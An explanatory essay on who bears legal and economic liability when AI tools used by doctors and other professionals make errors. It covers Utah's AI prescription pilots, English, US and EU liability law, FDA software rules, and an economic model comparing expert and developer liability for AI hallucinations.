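In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They said the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also said each refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients might otherwise spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it was safe because a physician was reviewing every refill. This is a good answer to a request for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's deeper worry about what happens when that review ends. The officials said the AI would have to be shown to be safe before each new stage.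 Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often the AI's decisions match those of physicians, but doesn't set a passing score.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself establish that the AI is safe to use alone. It adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Some signs need a physical check. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient requesting more of the blood pressure drug lisinopril, but the AI cannot. A doctor who renews the drug from a computer can't take it either, so the fair comparison is with how doctors actually handle renewals rather than with a full appointment.

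Critics quoted by Axios fear that people with addictions could trick the AI. The ban on controlled substances removes most of that risk, but Doctronic's drug list includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming.

The most basic objection is that patients lose a person who owes them a duty. A doctor who prescribes a drug becomes responsible for that patient's care and can lose a licence for neglecting it. The state can cancel its agreement with a company, but that does not give the patient a doctor. Doctronic's patients have the clinician who first prescribed the drug and must see a physician at regular intervals, but Nolla's patients may have nobody comparable.

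Nolla offers weekly check-ins and access to clinicians at any hour, which may be more contact than many people get after a doctor prescribes an acne cream, so patients may not lose much care. The gap is clearest when patients don't realise anything is wrong and so have no reason to ask for a clinician. This could happen if the AI mistook another skin condition for acne. A doctor might have made the same mistake, but would have had a duty to consider other conditions. If Nolla's agreement is to replace that duty, the company has to look for such patients itself.

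### How far the results will apply

Nolla's short drug list makes the trial safer but less informative. Topical acne drugs seldom cause serious harm, so the trial would probably go a year without a serious incident even if the AI were mediocre. Doctronic's list is much broader and includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, but a clinician has already chosen the treatment. Neither pilot can therefore show that an AI should choose a blood thinner for a new patient.

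Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to extend treatment to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state's three new pilots, announced in October, could also lead to care without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced outside evaluators at the same time. These evaluators could be most useful if they checked a random sample of prescriptions without seeing what the AI had recommended, and did the same for doctors' prescriptions.

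## Laws and contracts that decide who pays

Utah's agreement with Doctronic specified in writing who was responsible before the first patient used the service. Most doctors who use AI have no such agreement. If a patient is harmed, responsibility depends on negligence law, product liability law and the contract with the software company.

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, invented a test case for *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP practice uses an AI system that suggests warfarin doses from blood test results. The system wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her GP agrees. A week later she has a serious bleed and needs surgery and intensive care. Who compensates her depends on where she lives and possibly on when the software company put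 its product on the market.

### In England, the doctor is the easiest target

In England she would have to prove that the GP was negligent and that this caused the bleed. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, as long as their view withstands logical analysis. The courts have not yet clarified how this applies to a doctor who followed an AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, came closest to an answer in a legal statement published in July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

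According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks a professional who doesn't understand an AI tool will struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. A professional who fails to oversee the tool's output also risks being found negligent. The patient in the warfarin case would have a decent claim. A stomach illness can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so an expert witness might well say that a careful GP would have hesitated to raise the dose.

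In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a doctor using an AI that recommends diabetes treatment. The doctor doesn't know that the AI is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and so is harder to blame. Lawton and colleagues argue that the doctor may still absorb the liability, as a heat sink absorbs heat, because everyone else is harder to sue.

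To sue the software company, the patient has to prove a defect in an opaque system, which requires expensive experts. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product. Even when software is supplied inside a machine, courts judge the defect as of the date of supply, so a bad update a year later may not count. The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Suing the doctor requires less evidence, and the doctor's employer has the money to pay.

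NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, says in its guidance that patients are "far more likely" to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the AI's developer. It also tells clinicians always to check an AI's results before making a clinical decision.

But a doctor who is easy to sue may still win. If responsible doctors would all have trusted the diabetes tool, the Bolam test should protect the one who is sued. Clyde & Co expect defendants to argue this. If that defence succeeds, the patient would have to pursue the developer under a law that may not cover its product. So where no signer could have found the error, English negligence law may leave the cost with the patient rather than the doctor. Doctors are more at risk of becoming a liability sink where they could have checked the output in theory but not in the time available, because a judge who knows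 about the harm may underestimate how hard it was to prevent.

The taskforce also suggests that developers can owe patients a duty of care. In its example, described by Mandagere (2026) in *You could be liable for not using AI*, a developer may owe this duty if it should have known that its tool probably made harmful errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect. The case against the developer is therefore stronger when the signer had less chance of seeing the error. But a negligence claim could still fail if a reasonable programmer would not have foreseen the error.

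### When the hospital pays

English doctors rarely pay these damages themselves. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution's schemes cover NHS care. Doctors in private practice need their own indemnity or insurance.

Even if the hospital pays the damages, the doctor is still affected. Lawton and colleagues point out that vicarious liability starts with a finding that the individual was at fault. They also worry about "second victims", clinicians who suffer depression, anxiety or worse after harming a patient. Working out what went wrong can help clinicians recover, but this is difficult if nobody understands why the AI made its recommendation.

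An NHS trust also owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, so it probably cannot escape liability by blaming a defective AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. A patient might then win without proving that any individual doctor was careless, which could spare the doctor a finding of negligence. The trust could try to recover the money from the developer.

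It is unclear how far a hospital's non-delegable duty covers the use of AI. A hospital with this duty is normally liable for poor care provided by someone else, but an AI is not a legal person and can't be negligent. A court would therefore need a standard for judging the AI's performance, and Lawton and colleagues ask whether that standard should be a reasonable AI or a reasonable clinician. If it is a clinician, hospitals would pay for mistakes a competent doctor would have avoided, which seems fair to patients who did not choose the software.

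### Blamed for following, blamed for refusing

Medical Protection says doctors could be "left in a bind" because a doctor who follows bad AI advice may become a liability sink, bearing legal responsibility for the AI's error, while one who rejects good advice may also face a negligence claim. The taskforce adds that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an effective AI.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that American researchers have found evidence that doctors could face legal risk for disagreeing with AI. In earlier experiments, mock jurors blamed radiologists more for overriding a correct AI. These findings matter less in England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

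The bind is real but easy to exaggerate. A GP who rejects an AI's recommended dose because the patient has been vomiting, and records that reason, has a good defence even if the AI turns out to be right. Doctors already face both risks when a colleague gives them a second opinion, although they can ask the colleague to explain it.

Good records help protect clinicians, and Clyde & Co recommends that those who use chatbots document why they used the tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Somebody approving 60 drafts a day could spend longer on these notes than on the drafts. But if a professional should have kept a record and didn't, a court may treat the patient's evidence more generously.

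Clinicians' beliefs about liability could matter as much as the law. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), clinicians held simulated consultations with actors playing patients, using several kinds of AI support. Both the clinicians and the actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is too pessimistic a view of English law, but clinicians who believe it may switch the AI off.

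Lawton and colleagues would rather change the warfarin system itself. It could predict how the patient's blood would respond to each possible dose and leave the choice to the GP, instead of recommending a dose. They accept that the GP might still be liable, but for a decision the GP had actually made. This design would probably encourage GPs to think more, though a wrong prediction could mislead them as easily as a wrong recommendation.

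### What British reformers want

Medical Protection wants Parliament to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, but it does not ask for doctors to be immune. In the warfarin case, it says the GP keeps clinical responsibility and the developer should also be liable. The organisation has an interest in this because it supports doctors who face claims, but it is reasonable to argue that whoever controls the design should pay for its defects.

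Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, is more cautious about blaming the manufacturer. Negligence law lets a court examine everyone's conduct, including whether the manufacturer exaggerated what its tool could do (*Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, 2026). She thinks the hospital staff who buy an AI tool should have a duty to assess and monitor it, since busy doctors can't. She also notes that a manufacturer may be insolvent or in another country. These are good reasons to keep negligence claims, but not to reject strict liability, because the law can allow both.

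On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed something close to what Medical Protection wants. *Product liability* proposes counting software and AI as products however a company delivers them. Courts could also presume a defect when a claimant faces exceptional difficulties with evidence, unless the company proved otherwise. The consultation closes in January 2027 and the commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027, so a patient harmed before then will probably have to rely on the existing law.

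### The same claim in the United States

American patients sue doctors for malpractice under state law, usually with an expert witness to say what a competent doctor would have done. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says healthcare providers in most states remain "the liable party" when they use AI tools. He also describes a "standoff" between hospitals and AI companies over who will be responsible for more autonomous systems (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

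A hospital is normally liable for mistakes made by the doctors it employs, but many American doctors are independent contractors, for whom it may not be liable. The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was careless, such as by buying a poor tool or failing to train staff. To support that claim, she would need to know how the hospital chose and tested the software, which is much harder to find out than who signed the prescription.

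Suing the software company is harder still. American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), law professor Mindy Duffourc notes that the same gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another. She adds that the usual tests for defects work better for objects with fixed properties than for AI, which exhibits "behavior".

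Many states also expect the patient to show that a safer design was feasible. An engineer can do this for a faulty valve by pointing to a better one, but for an AI model the patient might need to show that a different version would have got her dose right without making more mistakes for other people.

In most states, the learned intermediary doctrine lets the maker of a prescription drug or medical device fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor instead, on the reasoning that the doctor understands the risks and knows the patient. If a court applied this doctrine to the warfarin software, the company could say it had warned the GP, and the GP would have to explain why the warning made no difference.

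The doctrine makes sense when the warning contains information the doctor can use. A GP who reads "Do not rely on this dose if the patient has recently been ill" knows when to be careful. A court could find "Output may contain errors" inadequate because it gives the GP no such guidance. The doctrine is also no defence to a claim that the product's design was defective.

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. The AMA argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm. That would sometimes be the doctor. If legislators shield doctors without making it easier to sue developers, patients like the woman on warfarin could lose the only claim they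 could realistically win.

### Contracts that make the user responsible

Software contracts can set in advance who pays when something goes wrong. A vendor can tell users to verify every output and can cap what it will pay if the software fails. Suppose a hospital pays £20,000 a year for an AI tool, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If an error costs a patient £200,000 and she recovers the money from the hospital, the hospital can get back at most £20,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor was entirely to blame.

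A cap like this does not stop the patient from suing the vendor, because she never signed the contract. The cap matters when the hospital or doctor tries to pass the cost on to the vendor. In England they can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but Lawton and colleagues warn that the contract may exclude that right.

The instruction to verify output also helps the vendor, who can treat the software's mistake as the user's failure to check. This gives the vendor less reason to find out whether users have time to do it.

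A company that sells a general-purpose AI system can fairly object that it cannot know whether a customer will use it to plan a holiday or adjust a warfarin dose. If it had to insure every use, it would charge everyone more or ban medical use. The objection is much weaker for a company that sells a warfarin dosing tool, because it knows what its customers will use the tool for.

Customers can also negotiate. NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree in advance how the NHS would recover its money. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small practice or a two-person law firm probably won't. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to customers, who are often less powerful and less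 able to prevent harm.

In medicine, Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Newsweek this might signal that more technology companies will accept shared liability. But Doctronic plans to end routine physician approval, so it has more reason than most vendors to expect lawsuits.

### The FDA's exemption for software that a doctor can check

American regulation gives vendors a further reason to keep a human approver. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

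- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic and monitoring equipment
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them

The warfarin tool might qualify for the exemption if it showed the GP the blood results and the dosing rules behind its recommendation. An AI that reads mammograms would not, because it analyses images. The warfarin tool would lose the exemption if the company sold it directly to patients, with no professional involved.

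In January 2026 the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software previously had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when there is only one good option, but it means a doctor can just approve the recommendation without the thought, however small, that choosing from a list requires.

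The FDA is stricter about time-critical decisions because it believes a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation independently when making one. It has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A warfarin adjustment can probably wait an hour, but if a GP has 40 of them to approve before lunch, each one becomes urgent in practice because of the workload rather than the patient's condition.

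The exemption depends on whether the vendor designs the software so that doctors can check its recommendations. Vendors don't control how long doctors spend reviewing, so a tool could qualify and then be used in a hospital where doctors don't check it. The condition still helps signers somewhat, because it encourages vendors to show the reasons behind a recommendation. A GP who can see that the tool ignored the patient's recent illness is more likely to catch the error than one who sees only a dose.

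British companies have a similar incentive. Lawton and colleagues say it is cheaper and quicker to bring a system to market as clinical support than as a diagnostic tool, and NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision. Because regulators reward companies for keeping a doctor in the loop, a company may do so without any cynical motive.

### The European Union makes developers easier to sue

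Now suppose the patient lives in Dublin, and the company first sold its warfarin tool in January 2027. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would give her a much better claim against the company. It expressly treats software and AI as products and imposes strict liability for defects, including those caused by later updates or by the AI's continued learning.

She would still have to show that the tool was defective and caused the bleed, but the directive makes both easier to prove. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them, provided she shows they are at least probable. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

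The directive also weakens two of the protections a signature gives a vendor. The company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured patient. The GP's carelessness also does not reduce what the company owes her, though national law may let the company recover part of the money from the GP. This second rule is probably the directive's most useful one for a doctor worried about becoming a liability sink, because the patient can get full compensation without suing the doctor.

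The ban on contracting out of liability protects the injured person, so a contract can still decide whether the hospital or the manufacturer bears the final cost. Medical Protection therefore goes a little too far when it suggests that manufacturers will no longer be able to dilute their responsibility through contracts with clinicians or hospitals.

The directive has other limits. A wrong recommendation does not prove that a product is defective, because the test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A tool that is more accurate than most doctors but wrong about one patient in 10,000 might pass that test. Companies can usually still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a client who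 loses a lawsuit because of an AI-drafted brief.

Weightmans, another law firm, point out that the new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the Dublin practice had bought a tool already on sale in 2025, the old rules would normally apply, though a substantial enough update might bring it under the new ones. Member states must also write the directive into national law by that date. A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so she might have to rely on the older national law in the meantime.

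Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland's post-Brexit arrangements, so a patient in Belfast could have a strict liability claim that a patient in Liverpool would not have.

California has taken a much smaller step, which moves little responsibility from signers to developers. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the patient sued in California, neither the warfarin company nor the GP could use that defence. But the law preserves other defences, so the company could still argue that the GP should have caught the error.

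### Who should pay?

Reformers disagree about where the cost should fall, and each arrangement would give signers different reasons to check.

| Arrangement | Who pays the patient | What the signer would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Full signer liability | The signer, or their employer or insurer | Check more carefully, or stop using the AI |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital or firm, even if no individual was careless | Report mistakes more openly, but perhaps check less |
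| Liability shared with the developer | The developer if the product is defective, and the signer if careless | Use the AI more willingly and keep checking |
| Risk pooling | An insurance scheme that doctors and developers fund | Change little, unless premiums depend on performance |
| Htin's duties | Whoever failed to make review workable or to carry it out | Ask for time and information, and use them |

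Full signer liability is simple. The patient knows whom to sue, the signer is nearby and usually insured, and nobody has to analyse a neural network. It also treats the signature as a promise. A GP who doesn't trust the warfarin tool can work out the dose without it. Full liability works well when the signer can find the errors and refuse the tool. When the signer can do neither, the threat of liability can't improve the check, and the developer has less reason to improve the product.

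Enterprise liability makes the organisation that sets the quotas pay for errors, so a hospital may notice that 60 drafts a day is too many. Doctors who don't fear a personal finding of fault may also be more willing to admit mistakes, which helps the hospital fix them. They may stop reading the drafts, but the hospital could still discipline a doctor who approved drafts unread, and would have a financial reason to do so.

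The hospital can't retrain the model, however, so there is a good case for making the developer share the cost. Devenney and Howells (2025), in *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context*, propose spreading liability across a network of those involved. But patients may then wait years while several defendants with separate lawyers blame each other. It would be better for one defendant to pay the patient in full and then recover the others' shares.

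Lawton and colleagues describe a risk-pooling proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would both pay into insurance for harm caused by AI. This would suit errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented, because negligence law gives patients no compensation for them. But if everyone pays the same premium, nobody gains by being careful, and insurers don't yet have much data for setting different ones.

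### A duty to make review workable

Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, wants to keep negligence but change what courts expect of each party. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts with the Learned Hand formula, which American judges sometimes use to decide whether someone was careless. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

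B < P × L

Suppose one in 1,000 warfarin recommendations would cause a bleed costing £200,000 if nobody caught it. The expected loss is £200 per recommendation, while a five-minute check costs perhaps £10 of the GP's time. If the check always works, skipping it looks negligent. If GPs catch a third of the errors, as doctors did in Biro's experiment, the check prevents about £67 of expected loss and is still worth doing. But if the AI relies on patterns that no human can see, the check prevents nothing.

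Htin says that in this last case the burden of checking "approaches infinity", so the formula stops working. It seems simpler to say that the GP can do a £10 check, but that it does no good. Either way, failing to do the check should not count as negligence.

The formula is more useful when a court applies it to the hospital. If 10,000 recommendations a year included ten harmful errors and GPs caught a third of them, the rest would cost about £1.33 million. If spending £50,000 on better software screens and more review time raised the share caught to half, the hospital would save around £330,000 a year. A hospital that refused to spend the money would be negligent under the formula, even though no GP had done anything wrong.

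Htin would therefore require organisations that deploy AI to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. The software should show how uncertain its answer is and which data it used. In some settings, reviewers should record their own reasoning before seeing the AI's answer. Staff should also practise on cases where the AI fails. Developers would have to follow recognised safety standards, and courts would presume a developer negligent if it could not prove that it had. Developers and deployers would both monitor the system after its release, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

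Htin prefers this to strict liability, which he thinks could burden innovation and open-source developers and is poorly suited to products that change after their sale. The EU directive partly addresses the objection about changing products, since it covers updates and continued learning. Htin's approach also has the main weakness of any negligence rule, which is that a patient who suffers a bleed could receive nothing if the developer followed the standards, the hospital designed the review well and the GP checked properly.

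The evidence for some of these design features is also modest. Doctors in the imaging experiments still made many errors when they were given explanations or formed their own view first. If courts treated such features as proof of reasonable care, hospitals could buy software with the right displays and leave the workload unchanged.

A stricter version of the duty would require hospitals to measure whether reviewers catch errors, for example by planting some. If the warfarin patient's GP had 40 doses to approve that morning, and the hospital's own tests showed that reviewers missed most errors at that pace, the patient would have strong evidence against the hospital, and the GP would have a much better defence.

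## An economic model of who should pay for AI errors

The Learned Hand formula treats the AI's error rate as fixed and compares the cost of a check with its expected benefit. But a liability rule can also change the error rate, because a developer who pays for errors has a reason to prevent them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, build a mathematical model that includes both checking and prevention. They compare rules under which either the expert who uses an AI or the company that develops it pays when a hallucination harms someone else. They find that making the expert pay can be the better rule only if it gets the expert to check.

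### When a liable expert checks

Suppose a surgeon has to choose between prescribing an established medicine and operating. The medicine is safe, and the model sets her gain from it at zero. Operating gives her a gain of V, but with probability q it is wrong for this patient and causes harm H. If that happens, she also suffers a loss d from damage to her reputation and distress at having hurt someone. A court can make somebody else pay for H, but she always bears d.

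An AI recommends for or against the operation. With probability ρ it is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. An AI with a ρ of 0.5 is right 75% of the time, because half of its hallucinations happen to be correct.

The surgeon can check the recommendation at a cost of k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm. If she finds a hallucination, she discards the recommendation and knows only what she knew before she asked for it.

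De Chiara and colleagues focus on acts too dangerous to take without good advice. If the AI recommends against operating, the doctor prescribes the medicine. If it recommends operating, she can ignore the advice, follow it unchecked, or check it and operate only if she finds nothing wrong.

Her choice depends on how likely it is that a favourable recommendation is a hallucination. Half of all hallucinations are favourable, while a reliable AI recommends operating only when the operation is right for the patient. The probability, h, is therefore:

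h = ½(1 − ρ) / [½(1 − ρ) + ρ(1 − q)]

If the surgeon is liable, a bad operation costs her L = H + d. Operating because of a hallucination brings her V and an expected loss of qL, so on average she is worse off by qL − V. Her three options are worth:

| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Ignore the recommendation | 0 |
| Follow it unchecked | (1 − h)V − h(qL − V) |
| Check, and follow if nothing looks wrong | (1 − h)V − (1 − m)h(qL − V) − k |

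Subtracting the second payoff from the third shows that checking beats following unchecked when:

mh(qL − V) > k

The left side is the chance that a check exposes a hallucination, multiplied by what she saves by not acting on it. As the AI improves, h falls and checking eventually stops being worthwhile. If the AI is bad enough, she does better to ignore it than to check it. She therefore checks only when its reliability is in the middle range.

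For some experts there is no such middle range. A check is most valuable when the surgeon would otherwise be torn between ignoring the AI and following it, which happens when h = V/(qL). If a check isn't worth its cost at that point, it never is. Substituting this value of h gives the condition for her ever to check:

m/k ≥ qL / [V(qL − V)]

### A worked example

The model includes no estimates of these quantities from real cases, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let V = 1, H = 4, d = 1, q = 0.4 and k = 0.1. A liable surgeon then loses 5 from a bad operation, and acting on a hallucination leaves her worse off by 1 on average. She will check at some level of reliability only if m is at least 0.2.

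| Chance that a check exposes a hallucination (m) | Ignores the AI | Checks | Follows it unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ρ below 0.22 | ρ from 0.22 to 0.85 | ρ above 0.85 |
| 0.3 | ρ below 0.43 | ρ from 0.43 to 0.63 | ρ above 0.63 |
| 0.15 | ρ below 0.45 | Never | ρ above 0.45 |

With m = 0.8, a check is worth its cost as long as more than one in eight favourable recommendations is a hallucination, which holds until ρ reaches about 0.85. With m = 0.3, more than one in three must be hallucinations, so she stops checking at a much lower ρ.

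The surgeon with m = 0.15 never checks. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Then 45% of favourable recommendations are hallucinations, and 18% of the operations she performs on the AI's advice harm the patient. She gains 1 from each operation and loses 0.91 on average, so she operates. A check would cost her 0.1 but save her only about 0.07 on average.

Skipping this check would not be negligent under the Learned Hand formula. She pays anyway, because the model's rule is strict liability.

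De Chiara and colleagues do not discuss moral crumple zones, so applying the term to this surgeon is an interpretation of their model. The term arguably fits because she pays for errors that her check would usually have missed. Once ρ is above 0.45, the liability rule also affects only who pays, since she would follow the same recommendations if the developer were liable.

The counterargument is that she could have prescribed the medicine. Below 0.45, liability is useful even without any checking, because it makes her refuse to act on an AI that isn't good enough. Above 0.45, she knowingly risks someone else's health because she expects to gain from it.

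The surgeon in the model also gets a discount when she is liable, because the developer charges the most she will pay. At a ρ of 0.5, she would pay up to 0.45 per use if the developer covered the damages, but only 0.05 if she had to cover them herself. The difference of 0.40 equals the damages she can expect to pay. A doctor whose hospital buys the software gets no such discount, even though the doctor may be the one a patient sues. The term "moral crumple zone" is therefore a better fit for an employee who cannot check the AI's work than for the self-employed expert in the model.

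### What happens when the developer pays

If the developer pays for H, the surgeon risks only her reputation. In the example, she would want to operate even if she knew the recommendation was a hallucination, because she gains 1 and her expected reputational loss is 0.4. She therefore never checks, no matter how reliable the AI is or how good she is at finding errors.

A surgeon who cares more about harming patients might still check. If d rises to 4 and m is 0.8, she checks when ρ is between 0.17 and 0.76. If she were liable as well, she would check when ρ is between 0.33 and 0.93. Shifting liability to the developer therefore makes her check an AI she should ignore, when ρ is between 0.17 and 0.33, and trust one she should still check, when ρ is between 0.76 and 0.93.

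By contrast, making the expert pay for harm gives the developer no financial reason to improve the AI's accuracy if buyers cannot observe it. The developer would spend money on the improvement but could not charge more for it. A liable developer has a reason to improve the AI until any further improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. In the original example, each additional percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.008 per use.

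That saving would fall by 80% if the expert checked with m = 0.8, because she would catch most of the errors before they harmed anyone. Better checkers can therefore lead to a less accurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can fall too far, because the developer considers its own savings but not the expert's.

There is a trade-off between the expert's checking and the developer's investment, and it changes as AI improves. Suppose the surgeon has m = 0.8 and the AI's ρ is 0.5 before the developer invests. If she is liable, she checks, and the total benefit net of all harm is about 0.195 per use. If the developer is liable, nobody checks, so the developer would have to raise ρ to 0.63 to match that benefit, even if the improvement were free. If ρ starts at 0.8, raising it to 0.82 is enough to match the benefit she would provide by checking at 0.8.

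De Chiara and colleagues prove a general version of this. Once the AI is reliable enough, making the developer liable is always better, and the AI reaches that point while a liable expert would still check its work. When the AI is less reliable, making the expert liable may be better, but only if it leads the expert to check. For the surgeon with m = 0.15, developer liability is never worse, because the surgeon wouldn't check even if liable.

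This is a strong economic argument against putting all the liability on signers who can't find the errors. But the surgeon's refusal to use a bad AI was useful, and developer liability removes her reason to refuse. In the model, the developer won't sell a bad AI. At a ρ of 0.3, the surgeon would pay 0.39 per use, while the developer would owe 0.56 in expected damages. This is less plausible for a general-purpose AI, because its developer may not know what each customer uses it for.

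Developer liability is also better for acts that are worth doing on average even without AI advice, which in the example means a q of 0.2 or less. The expert follows a favourable recommendation without checking it, whoever is liable, so only the effect on the developer's investment matters.

Splitting the damages gives the expert part of the incentive to check well and the developer part of the incentive to invest. As the expert's share grows, she makes better decisions about checking, but the developer invests less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also argues that AI deployers will check too little whenever they bear only part of the liability. It adds that checking produces tools and safety knowledge that benefit everyone, while each deployer pays the full cost of its own checks.

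### Making the developer pay only if the expert checked

The third rule makes the expert liable unless she checked the recommendation, in which case the developer pays. This seems fair to an expert who checked carefully and found no error, and it gives both sides a reason to prevent errors.

But the third rule can lead to a lot of pointless checking. The surgeon with m = 0.15 never checked when she was fully liable, because her checks cost more than they saved. Under this rule she would check whenever ρ was below about 0.92, since spending 0.1 spares her any chance of paying 4 in damages. She would still miss 85% of hallucinations. The surgeon with m = 0.8 would check an AI of any reliability up to 0.89, including one she would have ignored if fully liable.

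Those figures assume that a court can find out what the check revealed. If the court can prove only that a check took place, either surgeon could find a hallucination, keep quiet and operate anyway. She would gain 1, risk 0.4 in reputation and leave the developer to pay the damages. The check would then be a kind of nominal sign-off that costs 0.1 and does not benefit the patient.

De Chiara and colleagues find that full expert liability is never strictly the best of the three rules when courts can verify both the expert's check and its result. It can be the best if courts can't verify the result, the expert has little reputation at stake and the AI is in the range where checking is worthwhile. They acknowledge that proving what an expert did could be very expensive.

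The third rule also stops working once the AI is so reliable that experts no longer check it. The developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve the product further, so ordinary developer liability is better in that case.

### Who controls the cost of checking

In the model, m and k are fixed facts about the expert, but an employer can change both. If a hospital triples a surgeon's workload, each check takes time from something more urgent, so k rises. In the example, even the surgeon with m = 0.8 stops checking if k goes above 0.4. The model doesn't include an employer, so it can't be used to determine whether the hospital should pay for this.

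An expert may also get worse at finding errors as the AI improves, as doctors might when they get used to good drafts. Suppose ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the surgeon's m falls from 0.8 to 0.3. She stops checking, though she would have continued if m had stayed at 0.8.

Employers may find it hard to prevent this with pay. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Some organisations might therefore do better with a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged, or with no reviewers. The expert in De Chiara's model pays for her own mistakes, so she stops checking at about the right time. A salaried employee may stop much earlier, and an employer who sees no reported errors can't easily tell whether there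 were any.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models users whose attention varies. In its example, an AI such as a self-driving system handles some situations alone and leaves the rest to its user. A basic version needs help 60% of the time and an advanced one 20%. Users of the advanced version are less attentive, so they cause an average harm of 30 instead of 20 each time they step in. The advanced version is still slightly better for society, with a total cost of 39 compared with 41.

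If users pay for the harm, the developer earns 11 from the basic version and 7 from the advanced one, so it sells the basic one. If the developer pays, it loses 1 on the basic version and earns 1 on the advanced one, so it sells the advanced one. But it can then earn 2 by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of users who know that their attention slips. The others don't realise how much harm the AI would save them from, so they won't pay the higher price. Developer liability can therefore lead to a better product but exclude the users who are unaware of their own lapses.

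### Experts who cannot pay

Liability for 4 in damages does little to deter someone who has only 1. In the worked example, a surgeon who could pay at most 1.5 would follow every favourable recommendation without checking it, just as she would if the developer were liable. The patient would recover less than half of the loss from her, and the developer would still have no reason to invest.

Insurance would compensate the patient, but if premiums were flat, the expert would have no more reason to check. As Obidzinski and Oytana explain, Hay and Spier proposed in 2005 that the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. This would protect patients and give developers some reason to improve their products, though the expert would still risk only what she owns.

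### A model that favours making the user pay

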